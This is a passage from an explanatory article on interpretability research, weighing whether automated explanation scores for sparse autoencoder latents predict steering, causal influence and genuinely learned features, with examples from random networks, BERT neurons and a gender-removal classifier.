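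The concept rating may also explain part of the gap, because its concepts come from automated descriptions of what activates each latent. A latent that strongly changes the output in some other way would get a low rating. In *From Input to Output*, about 70 percent of latents had an effect that differed in meaning from their input. The same latents might get higher steering scores with output-centric descriptions.

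People who rated activating passages would probably have predicted steering no better than the explanation scores did, because they would have lacked the same information. An expert who increased a latent's activation and read the model's output would quickly notice if nothing changed. Parkhamchuk and Payne's experts could do this on Neuronpedia, but doing it for 90 SAEs with about 16,000 latents each would take a long time.

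### Readable features that aren't mechanisms

One reply to many of these findings is that explanation scores were never supposed to measure mechanisms. On this view, a latent in a random network can fire on "tasks" and deserve a high score for the explanation "the word 'tasks'", but the score doesn't show that training produced the latent or that the model uses it.

Several of the researchers accept much of this. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng check only explanations of what activates a feature, not of its effect on the output. Heap and colleagues say that an SAE might be faithfully describing a random network's simple computation, and that their results don't mean SAEs learn nothing from trained models. Wang, Hu and colleagues expect explanations to remain useful for tasks such as filtering data, even if the scores poorly predict which SAE steers best.

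The reply works for the random networks, the causal tests and steering, but not for BERT or sensitivity, where the failures are in what explanation scores are supposed to measure. "Questions about the meaning of songs" incorrectly describes when BERT's neuron 221 fires, and a latent that doesn't activate on most texts matching its explanation isn't readable in any useful sense.

The reply also limits what researchers can claim from a high average score. To claim that an SAE has found concepts the model learned, they need to compare it with a random network, because the score would have been similar without any learning. The scores may be enough to show that one SAE is easier to read than another.

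How much a mechanism matters depends on the use. Someone who wants to find every passage about medical doses in a collection needs a latent with a correct explanation and high sensitivity, whether or not the model uses that latent. Someone who wants to remove a behaviour needs to know that the latent causes it. When Marks and colleagues removed gender from their classifier of professors and nurses, they had to measure the latents' influence to find which ones mattered and read them to find which were about gender.
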